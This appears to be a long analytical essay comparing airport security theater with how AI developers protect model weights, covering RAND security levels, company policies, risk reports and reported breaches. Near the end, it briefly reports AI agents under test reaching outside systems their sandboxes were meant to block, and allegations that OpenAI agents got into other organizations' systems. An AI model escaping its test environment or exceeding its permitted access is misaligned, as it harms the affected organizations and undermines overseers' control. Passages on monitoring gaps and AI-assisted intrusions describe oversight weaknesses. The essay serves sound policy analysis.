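*Visible Counterterrorism Measures in Urban Spaces* (Dalgaard-Nielsen, Laisen and Wandorf, 2016) asked Danes what made them feel safe or unsafe in crowded places. By contrast, fences, cameras and uniformed guards apparently made them feel safer. This surprised the researchers, because many scholars had argued that such measures cause fear. Danes may trust the authorities who install such measures more than people in many other countries would.

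These results mostly fit Schneier's condition. Visible security can calm people who are already frightened, but it may alarm people who weren't thinking about danger. If so, soldiers at an airport could have reassured passengers in October 2001 but might worry them on an ordinary day now. Nobody appears to have tested the effect of visible security at an airport by adding or removing one visible check on randomly chosen days and asking passengers how safe they feel.

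### After a visible failure

Civil-liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union argue that reassurance from security theater cannot last. They say the measures will eventually fail, and people will then feel less secure than before and lose faith in the officials responsible. The leak of the covert-test results in June 2015 was close to a natural test of this prediction.

Confidence in the TSA was much lower after the leak than it had been three years earlier. In July 2012, 41 percent of 1,014 adults told Gallup that TSA screening was extremely or very effective at preventing terrorism on American aircraft (Newport and Ander, *Americans' Views of TSA More Positive Than Negative*). YouGov (2015) asked almost the same question of about 1,000 adults on June 3 and 4, 2015, two days after the story broke, and 12 percent gave those answers. The leak may explain only part of the difference,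 because Gallup used the telephone and YouGov an online panel, and a lot had happened in three years. Of YouGov's respondents, 40 percent had followed the news very or somewhat closely, and a third had not followed it at all.

People lost faith in the checkpoint but did not want to abolish it. In the same survey, 58 percent called screening a necessary intrusion to keep air travel safe, while 27 percent thought it overly intrusive and of little use. Gallup also polled people from June 2 to 7, and 67 percent had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the government to protect citizens from terrorism, down from 70 percent in 2013. That figure fell to 55 percent in December, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, and was back at 70 percent in 2017. The failed tests seem to have damaged the TSA's reputation without much affecting how protected people felt overall.

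The damage to public confidence in the TSA may not have lasted either. In December 2021, 77 percent of 1,000 adults told YouGov that airport security was very or somewhat likely to stop someone smuggling a weapon onto a plane, and 12 percent thought it unlikely. In June 2015, 43 percent had been very or somewhat confident that the TSA would catch a terrorist trying to board. The questions differ, so the true recovery may be smaller. Respondents in 2021 rated dogs, carry-on X-rays and body scanners most effective, although the tests that screeners failed in 2015 had centered on body scanners. They rated removing shoes and laptops and limiting liquids least effective.

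The 2021 answers suggest that reassurance may last too long. An audience member at a 2008 talk by Schneier raised this problem, according to *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*. If theater makes people feel better about a threat and the threat then grows, they will still feel reassured and underestimate the danger.

People in 2021 who thought that flying was safe were right, because attacks on airliners are very rare. But the published test results suggest that people were wrong if they thought the checkpoint would probably catch a hidden weapon. That mistake does little harm to ordinary passengers, who would board the plane either way. It matters more for voters and members of Congress, who decide whether to pay for better security.

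### Whether reassurance makes officials careless

The most serious criticism of security theater is that it makes the people in charge less careful. Schneier complained that politicians and companies use it to make people feel secure "without doing the hard work of actually making us secure". His hospital example suggests how this could happen. A jury in an abduction case may side with a weeping mother whatever the statistics, so the ankle tags protect the hospital against lawsuits even if they hardly protect the babies. A hospital with that protection has less reason to look for other weaknesses.

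There is very little evidence that officials become careless when the public is calm. None of the surveys and experiments above measured what officials did once the public felt reassured. The removal of the TSA's head after the 2015 leak fits the theory, since earlier audits that the public barely noticed led to no such removal. But that is a single case, and it shows only that embarrassment can make officials act.

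A proper test would compare public confidence in screening with the miss rates in covert tests over many years, but the government classifies most of those rates. Hospitals could study the question more easily by having testers try to carry a doll out of maternity wards with and without ankle tags, and recording how often a nurse stopped them before they reached the door.

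## What AI developers claim about their security, and what reviewers find

AI developers also ask people to trust defenses that outsiders can't test, above all those around the model weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters and monitoring that the developer imposes on its customers. Congress heard about the failed airport tests from an inspector general, but no comparable official has reported how often testers manage to steal a model. Outsiders have to judge the security of the weights from the companies' own documents, critics' close readings of those documents, and leaks.

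### RAND's five levels

Most discussions of AI developers' security use a scale from a 2024 report on securing model weights by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. The scale ranks a company's defenses by the most capable attacker they can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the defenses can probably stop | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step logins and prompt software updates |
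| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Security reviews of suppliers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A second person's approval before anyone can reach the weights |
| SL4 | Leading hacking institutions, in most of their standard operations | Computers that run only approved software, and hardware that limits outgoing data |
| SL5 | The top hacking institutions, in most of their top-priority operations | Computers with no connection to outside networks |

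An insider is someone who already has access, such as an employee. The institutions at the top two levels are mainly the intelligence agencies of powerful states. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* reproduces RAND's wording for the top three levels and identifies the two SL4 controls. The other controls in the table are examples of what each kind of attacker calls for. RAND says an SL3 or SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but says more cautiously that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

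A company can have some SL4 controls and still fall short of SL3. A bomber has to get past an airport's security layers one after another, but a thief can choose between several routes to a model's weights, such as a hacked laptop, a bribed employee or a supplier's software. If a company stopped 95 percent of attempts by the first two routes and 40 percent by the third (these numbers are invented), a well-informed thief would take the third and succeed 60 percent of the time, however good the other defenses were.

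Attack Surface AI found in 2026 that Anthropic let its computers run only approved software, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limited how much data could leave its systems, but it enforced the limit through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement. Attack Surface AI still rated the leading developers at roughly SL3 overall.

### What four developers claim

By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models, and eleven of those policies covered the security of model weights, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

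These promises became more important during 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons. Until then, the companies had argued that their models were safe because the models lacked such abilities. After that, the models' safety depended on stopping extremists from misusing the public version and from stealing the weights. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, compared the companies' claims in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. The table gives his findings for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as of 2025, and Anthropic's position as of August 2026.

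| Developer | Attackers it claims to stop | What it leaves out | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies | States using new methods; sophisticated insiders | Ten named controls, with some caveats redacted |
| OpenAI | Names none | Not stated | General security themes |
| Google DeepMind | Those at RAND's SL2 | Anyone more capable | A statement that it meets SL2 |
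| xAI | "A motivated non-state actor" | States, by implication | None |

Stein-Perlman found Google DeepMind's claim "totally credible" because SL2 is a modest level, although the company didn't justify the claim. He also thought SL2 was too low for the models of the time, since criminals might steal the weights and publish them. He considered xAI's claim very implausible, because few technology companies are that secure and xAI had given no reason to think it was an exception.

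OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but did not say which attackers it had in mind. Its Preparedness Framework describes a security standard for models with "High" capability, but Stein-Perlman thought the standard was too vague for anyone to tell whether OpenAI met it. He guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. The framework also calls for public summaries of the company's security audits, but he noted that OpenAI had ignored similar commitments before.

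OpenAI may be more secure than its documents suggest. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times article, lists measures that people at the company described to the newspaper. OpenAI kept much of its technology on computers disconnected from the internet, used fingerprint scans at some doors, and blocked internet connections that hadn't been specifically approved. Staff working on a secret model had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in shared offices. But a list of measures doesn't show which attackers they would stop, and the TSA could have given an equally impressive list before the 2015 tests.

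Developers' policies for future models set only slightly higher security targets. AI Lab Watch found that developers planned for SL3 or SL4 even for very powerful systems. Google DeepMind recommended about SL4 for AI that could replace humans in AI research, but emphasized that this was only a recommendation. OpenAI said it would define a stricter standard later, and Anthropic promised protection against states at a later stage.

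Several of the policies also let developers lower their safeguards if competitors don't match them. OpenAI would do so only after confirming that a rival had released a dangerous system without comparable protection. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than that rival. Google DeepMind said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

### How Anthropic narrowed the insider threat

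Anthropic's policy has its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL), separate from RAND's. ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to be "highly protected" against non-state attackers before it releases such a model. These attackers include the company's own employees, terrorists, criminal hackers and corporate espionage teams. The requirement does not cover states that target the company with new methods, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

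Until May 2025 the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. On May 14 Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude every sophisticated insider, which it defined as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic still promised to guard against the rest of its staff, a threat it called basic insider risk. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

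Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates and refers readers to the changelog for details. A possible justification, found in the policy, is that safeguards should be proportional to the risk. ASL-3 is meant to keep small groups with limited skills from getting help with weapons, and such a group is unlikely to have a recruit with access to Anthropic's most sensitive machines.

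Stein-Perlman called the exclusion "dubious" because it probably covers many people, and because a company that can't stop its insiders can't stop many outsiders either. An outsider who can hack an employee's account doesn't need to recruit the employee. Stein-Perlman also objected that Anthropic changed the standard just before it had to meet it, "presumably because Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard".

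The argument about hacked accounts is sound, but its force depends on how many people have access. Suppose each of them has a 2 percent chance of losing control of their account to a hacker in a given year. These chances are invented, and I assume that they are independent. If 100 people have access, the chance that the hacker gets at least one account is

1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87.

With ten people, the hacker's chance is about 18 percent. If reaching the weights takes a second person's approval, the hacker needs two of the ten accounts, and the chance falls below 2 percent. The exclusion matters much less at a company where few people have access and nobody can act alone.

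Critics dispute how many people the exclusion covers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on a discussion forum, points out that the standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Staff at a cloud company may be able to reach the machines that run a customer's model, even if nobody has authorized them to touch the weights. If they count as sophisticated insiders, the exclusion extends to people who don't work for Anthropic, which a reader of the footnote would hardly guess. If they count as corporate spies, Anthropic has promised to stop them, and the post argues that it probably can't.

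Stein-Perlman's explanation of the timing is a guess. Anthropic may have been unable to meet its standard, or it may have reread the standard and found it stricter than the threat required. Outsiders can't tell which, but either way Anthropic changed the standard shortly before having to meet it. The exclusion also weakens the standard against the extremists it is meant to stop, because a capable thief could sell the weights, publish them or store them carelessly, and they might then reach people who could never have stolen them. Stein-Perlman noted that the companies avoid discussing this possibility.

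Anthropic disclosed the exclusion. A footnote to its announcement of ASL-3, reproduced on AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects quotations from AI documents, said that sophisticated insiders and most state threats were out of scope. A reader who skipped the footnotes would have thought the company's security was better than the company itself did. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders.

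Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The earlier version had promised that Anthropic itself would be able to stop state attackers before its models could dramatically speed up AI research. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version recommends that the industry reach RAND's SL4 and protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive. Learn Anthropic's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of the announcement, reports that the company cited RAND's view that strong protection against states is not currently possible.

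### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, and the second, on August 14, 2026, described the limits of its security in more detail. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, summarizes the appendix on model weights. Anthropic aims its protections at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It says they don't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading AI developer, itself included, has protections that do.

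Anthropic also gave three reasons why the problem is getting harder. It keeps adding computers at different providers, some more secure than others, so attackers have more places to try. AI models are improving faster than defenses, which helps attackers. And as Anthropic makes it harder to extract a model's abilities by legitimate-looking means, such as training a copy on its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

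The appendix lists ten controls, among them limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. The redactions may be as justified as the secrecy around the TSA's test results, but they prevent readers from judging whether the ten controls together amount to SL3.

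A company can be wrong about its own safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI programs that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that switched them off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so the gap could not show up in the logs. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

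The report also discloses that Anthropic examined a quarter of the consequential actions taken by its common internal coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the danger from misbehaving models all occurred in that second group. At a rate of 0.2 percent, the chance of examining at least one of ten separate incidents is about 2 percent.

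The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that Anthropic had disclosed more than it had to, including some alarming information, and viewed the company slightly more favorably for it, provided it wasn't omitting the worst. Outsiders could check for such omissions only through an independent review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on choosing external reviewers and on their access. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review of a risk report but did not request one for this report.

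### The December 2026 report

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah. A Greek summary of the article in newmoney adds that the assessments measured how well the companies could resist theft, and did not find that anyone had stolen a model.

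The report came two days after the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. A foreign intelligence agency has one more reason to steal a model if it can help break the codes that protect banks and governments.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state like China. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that she said doing better would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow research. She thought the companies would also need classified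 threat assessments and expertise from the government. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account that includes both replies, reports that Anthropic accepted that it had to invest more in defending against advanced state threats. OpenAI said that the security of its models was among its main priorities and that it used many layers of protection, including AI. OpenAI did not say in its reply whether it was at SL3.

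Anthropic's own documents support the report's conclusion about that company. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but Anthropic's standard excludes the insiders who are best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic could therefore meet its own standard exactly and still be just below SL3. The claim about OpenAI has no such support, because OpenAI's published standard doesn't specify which attackers it would stop.

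### What each kind of evidence is worth

A policy is weak evidence of what a company intends to do. Anthropic promised to stop state attackers, but it replaced the document less than a year after issuing the version quoted above. AI Lab Watch predicted in 2025 that companies would probably abandon their costlier security plans. A policy is still useful if it names an attacker, because critics can hold the company to it. Stein-Perlman, for example, could object to Anthropic's footnote because the company had put it in writing.

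Self-attestation, a company's own statement that it meets a standard, shows what the company is willing to sign. If the claim is specific, a theft by an attacker the company said it could stop would prove it false, which gives the company a reason to be careful. Hardly anything could disprove a claim that the company has "sufficiently minimized" a risk. Even an honest and specific statement may be wrong. In January 2026, Anthropic could have sincerely stated that it ran the classifiers on its models, even though the contractors' conversations were unfiltered.

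The reviews behind the December report could be the best evidence, because the reviewers may have seen the systems themselves. But the published accounts leave out who the reviewers were, when they did the work and whether they tried to steal anything. GAO criticized the TSA's laboratory tests of body scanners for leaving out how officers used the machines, and an audit based on interviews with the security team and a checklist of controls has the same weakness. The 2015 airport leak at least gave a count of failures, and the inspector general later testified about the testing. A level on a five-step scale is a judgment, and two competent reviewers might disagree about whether a company is at SL3 or just below it.

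Admitting a security gap is the opposite of security theater, because it makes people feel less secure without changing the security itself. An admission is also more believable than a boast, because it gives customers and regulators a reason to worry. By this measure, Anthropic does best of the four companies. Google DeepMind's 2025 claim was modest enough to believe, and the company said plainly that it was not claiming to keep out well-resourced thieves. OpenAI and xAI asserted that their security was adequate without giving outsiders a way to check. Their statements are therefore closer to theater, but that doesn't prove their defenses are worse.

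The statement that no developer meets the bar is probably true, but such candor can also make the gap sound normal, and a company could repeat it every six months without closing the gap. A useful test of progress is whether Anthropic's next risk report names controls that this one did not.

### The case for imperfect security

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage argues against the view that nobody can stop a determined state and that heavy spending on security may therefore be theater. He concedes much of this view, including that attackers need to succeed only once. The sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant with the Stuxnet program reportedly cost about a billion dollars, more than most defenders can plan for. He also accepts that a company that slowed its research by half to become secure would lose to its competitors, who are at most a few months behind.

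Brundage proposes concentrating protection on fewer things. He would not try to keep most algorithmic secrets for long, because an employee can remember an idea for a better algorithm and explain it in a sentence or two. Model weights are easier to protect because they are large and almost nobody needs a copy. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and customers and most researchers only need to send it questions and get answers. A company can therefore restrict what data leaves the building without making the model useless.

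A thief could copy a two-terabyte file in 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second. At a megabyte per second he would need 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. But a limit on transfer speed has to leave room for the model's ordinary answers, and at a popular service these add up to a lot of traffic in which a patient thief could hide. Brundage suggests allowing only certain kinds of data through each cable and reviewing anything that doesn't fit.

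Brundage points to cases where security has worked for decades. Countries with nuclear weapons have generally kept them from thieves while also keeping them ready for use. The organizations that vouch for the identity of websites guard secret keys that would be worth billions to a criminal, and people still shop online every day. Both are easier to secure than AI, because a key is tiny and seldom has to change, while developers constantly retrain their models and run them on many machines. He thinks better hardware and software can narrow the gap, especially if governments help pay for the research and companies share designs.

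One objection is that a rival doesn't need the weights if he can train his own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Brundage replies that such copies still fall short of the best models, so some attackers will want the original weights. Even an imperfect defense is useful if it makes stealing the weights cost more than training a similar model, and each improvement puts theft out of reach for some attackers. The argument for deterrence at airports is the same and has the same weakness. A state that can't train a comparable model at any price, perhaps because it lacks the chips, would still find an expensive theft worthwhile.

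Stein-Perlman agrees that the costs are real, and he doesn't think a company should adopt SL5 alone, because less careful rivals would overtake it. He wants developers to become able to switch to SL5 quickly, which he expects to take at least a couple of years. He also wants them to say openly what security they would choose if they had no competitors. Brundage's picture of success includes repeated attempts by well-funded testers to extract the weights. Neither the policies nor the leaked reviews provide this kind of testing.

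## Reported breaches at AI developers

The closest public evidence of how well AI developers' defenses work is a handful of reported break-ins. Like a doctor's report of one patient's bad reaction to a drug, a reported break-in shows that a defense can fail but not how often it does. The useful details are what defense was in place, how it failed, who noticed, and how the public found out.

### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

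By April 2023, a hacker had got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their newest technology and copied details of its design. Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024) summarizes a July 2024 New York Times story based on two people familiar with the incident. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. It remains unclear how the hacker got in and who noticed.

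OpenAI's executives told the staff about the break-in at a company meeting that April, and told the board. They told nobody else, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, adds that they did not inform the police or the FBI because they did not believe the hacker had links to a foreign government. The public learned of the break-in about 15 months after the staff did, only because two people talked to a reporter.

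Neither of OpenAI's reasons is very good. Model weights contain no customer records, so the same rule would let a company keep the theft of a whole model secret. The executives may have been right about the hacker, but a foreign intelligence service would try to look like a lone criminal, and government investigators were better placed to tell the difference.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

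Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, that more than 40 companies could use it to find and fix flaws in their own code, instead of releasing it to everyone. IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among them. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, said his first reaction was, "Wow, that's a big target," and warned that the project would collect information about software flaws that governments and hackers would want.

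Attack Surface AI reports that a group of unauthorized users reached the model on the day of the announcement, through access Anthropic had given an outside contractor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a worker at the contractor who got in and then let colleagues use the model. The group could guess where Anthropic kept the model online because a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that works for AI developers, had revealed how Anthropic named its earlier models.

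Bloomberg broke the story later that month, citing a person familiar with the matter. The next day Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had found no sign that the breach extended beyond the contractor's systems. It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the group before Bloomberg did.

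Nobody is reported to have stolen the model's weights. But people Anthropic had not approved were using a model it had restricted because of what people might do with it. The group reportedly asked for nothing more dangerous than simple websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. Anthropic's monitoring may therefore have had some deterrent value, since it seems to have discouraged the group from using the model's dangerous abilities, though a determined criminal might have taken the risk.

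Anthropic had made other mistakes the month before. According to Attack Surface AI, a wrong setting in its web publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company then accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic could hardly have kept these mistakes quiet, because the material was in public view.

### A forum login that opened OpenAI's code, July 2026

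OpenAI runs a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. The startup Hacktron AI used the program to demonstrate a break-in with the help of Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, which republishes the Wall Street Journal's story, gives the fullest account.

On July 23, 2026, Hacktron's researchers found a flaw in Discourse, the software that runs OpenAI's public discussion forum. They used a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to vetted security specialists, but it could not write a working attack. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had written one. On the forum's server the researchers found login tokens, strings of characters that prove a user has signed in. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees.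 Through one employee's account the researchers could read OpenAI's private code and suggest changes to it.

People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that this code contains many of the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not the model weights. The researchers stopped once they realized they could reach sensitive data. As proof, they suggested adding their company's name to a documentation file, but OpenAI did not accept the change.

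The headline of Rao (2026), *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, makes the break-in sound broader than one employee's account, but the route from that account to the code was still serious. The researchers told CBS News, in *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026), that they needed less than 72 hours. According to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*, the break-in was part of a two-month project in which three people spent under $3,000 on AI use and also found flaws in Slack, Zoom and Meta's systems. OpenAI paid them $6,500. Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* cautions that skilled people directed the work, so the case doesn't establish that Claude could have done it alone.

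Discourse fixed its flaw on July 25, the same day it learned of the problem. OpenAI's mistake was letting a login for a public forum give access to so much else. OpenAI canceled the affected tokens, limited what new ones could do, and reported finding only "limited reads" of private material in its records. The story became public in September, a reasonable delay because publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers.

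Hacktron broke in despite the fingerprint scanners and disconnected computers that people at OpenAI had described in 2025. After this break-in and a separate security failure in July, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defense. Greg Brockman, its president, said they found "a number of serious issues and we fixed them", so there were more weaknesses than the one Hacktron reported.

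### Two more cases in October 2026

On October 26 the Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security startup, had broken into Anthropic's business systems and disclosed the breach through the company's bug bounty program. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days and failed, and its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. The agents reached salary data, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that nobody had reached source code or model weights.

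Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Cathedral sells security to the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that Cathedral said it kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, an outside security executive whom the Post asked to review the findings, thought they were significant and that Anthropic could have done much better.

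The other case involves an insider. On October 13 the Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer, whom it accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that OpenAI had found the device. It also reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that staff had been complaining about lax security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. They complained, for example, that anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects.

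OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company's recent actions "show that program doing its job". This is a fair point, since a company that never looked for recorders would have had no incident to report. But one discovered recorder, like one gun confiscated at a checkpoint, doesn't show how many others went undetected.

Hacktron stopped voluntarily and Cathedral says it held back, so neither seriously tested the protections around the models. Infobae nevertheless concludes that those protections stopped the intruders.

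### Why break-ins give no failure rate

In the leaked 2015 airport results, screeners failed 67 of 70 tests. When a breach at an AI developer becomes public, the number of attempts is unknown. Hacktron's entry into OpenAI's code would mean a failure rate of 100 percent if no other team tried that month, but 0.1 percent if a thousand teams tried and only Hacktron succeeded.

Bug bounty programs make this worse because they pay only for successes. Cathedral's early failures are public only because its agents later succeeded. OpenAI calls itself one of the most targeted organizations in the world, which suggests that most attempts fail, but it has not said how many there are. An "attempt" is also hard to define, since it could range from a single fraudulent email to a year of work by an intelligence agency.

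In letters dated September 30, 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights. He also asked how the companies protect the weights. Alper notes in the Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few thefts of weights are known, although OpenAI and Anthropic have often complained that Chinese companies train models on their models' answers. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to Reuters. Full replies would help, but they could cover only the attempts the companies noticed.

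In 2026, AI agents under test also reached outside systems that their test environments were meant to block. Anthropic found three such cases in 141,006 test runs, according to Financial Express. It could calculate that rate because it had a record of every run, but no company has a complete record of attempts to steal from it.

Companies also choose much of what they disclose. Inc. Russia reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over unsafe testing, citing at least 80 security incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI had notified dozens of organizations that its agents had got into their systems, and most of those cases had never been public. OpenAI denies neglecting safety, and it had published a technical report on the largest incident. Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that OpenAI has also introduced a framework for reporting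 its models' misbehavior faster and more systematically. The framework may help, but OpenAI designed it itself, and it covers what the company's models do, not thefts from the company.

The company may not know about a theft, because a copied file stays where it was. According to Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's AI espionage disclosure*, critics of an earlier Anthropic report on Chinese hackers argued that the ideal operation for state hackers is one that nobody detects.

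### What an absence of known thefts is worth

No known theft of a company's weights is still some evidence that its defenses are good. How much depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves have a 50 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from a badly defended developer and a 5 percent chance with a well-defended one. If v is the chance that the public learns of a successful theft, a year without a known theft is

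(1 − 0.05v) / (1 − 0.5v)

times as likely at the well-defended developer. The table shows how far such a year should move someone who began by thinking that good and bad defenses were equally likely.

| Chance that a theft becomes public | How many times as likely a quiet year is with good defenses | Confidence that defenses are good, after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 57% |
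| 10% | 1.05 | 51% |

If thefts usually stay hidden, a year with no reported thefts is almost no evidence of good security. A covert test can provide much stronger evidence because the testers know about every success. If 70 realistic and independent attempts to copy a model's weights all failed, we could be 95 percent confident that such attempts succeed less than about 4.2 percent of the time, because at any higher rate the chance of 70 straight failures would be below 5 percent.

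The chance that a theft is discovered also depends on the thief. Criminals might try to sell the weights, and activists might publish them, so the lack of known thefts is modest evidence that developers have kept such people out. An intelligence agency would more likely run the model in secret, and the developer might never have reason to suspect that a copy existed.

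## Which AI security measures risk reassuring without protecting

Outsiders don't have a miss rate for AI companies' defenses, but they can still ask how each defense works and whether anyone would find out if it failed. The airport record suggests five questions.

- Does the measure name an attacker? A defense that keeps out amateurs may do nothing against an intelligence agency, and a company that never specifies the attacker can never turn out to be wrong.
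- Has an independent team tried to beat the whole system? The TSA had tested its body scanners in the laboratory, but the failures of 2015 also involved officers and pat-downs.
- Does the result reach someone who can order a fix? The TSA was slow to deal with the weaknesses that its own testers reported.
- Does anyone retest the fix? The TSA's repairs to checked-luggage screening had made no noticeable difference when testers returned in 2014.
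- Would the company still use the measure if nobody saw it? The soldiers who stood in airports with empty guns were useful only because people could see them.

One bad answer doesn't make a measure theater, but if most of the answers are bad, people have little reason to feel reassured by the measure. The table gives answers for eight measures that AI developers use or have promised. These answers are judgments based on public information, and companies may have run unpublished tests.

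| Measure | Names an attacker? | Independent attack on the whole system? | Findings reach someone who can order a fix? | Retest after a fix? | Still in use if unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance certificates | No | No | Yes, managers | At the next audit | No |
| Promises with an undefined standard | No | No | There are no findings | No | No |
| Invitation-only releases | Loosely | None published | Yes, the developer | Unknown | Probably |
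| Bug bounties | No | Only on parts of it | Yes, the developer | Unknown | Yes |
| Limits on outbound data | A thief copying the weights | None published | Yes, the developer | Unknown | Yes |
| Weights tied to approved chips | A customer who runs the model | None published | Yes, the developer | Too new to know | Yes |
| Former intelligence staff | Foreign spies | None published | Depends on the job | Unknown | Partly |
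| Audits under the White House accord | No | Not required | Yes, a board committee | Not required | Unclear |

### Certificates and undefined promises

Business customers often ask a software company for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's security controls, or for a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The auditor mainly checks that the company has sensible rules and follows them, for example by canceling the accounts of employees who leave. Such rules close gaps that amateurs and opportunistic hackers exploit. But neither audit requires the auditor to try to break in, and a company could pass both and still have little chance of keeping out a determined intelligence agency.

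Similar checks have failed in other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines seven American systems for making companies meet security standards, in fields such as nuclear power, electricity and health care. Businesses that handle payment cards have to pass automated scans for known weaknesses, but some scanners missed them, and some businesses with serious holes got certificates anyway.

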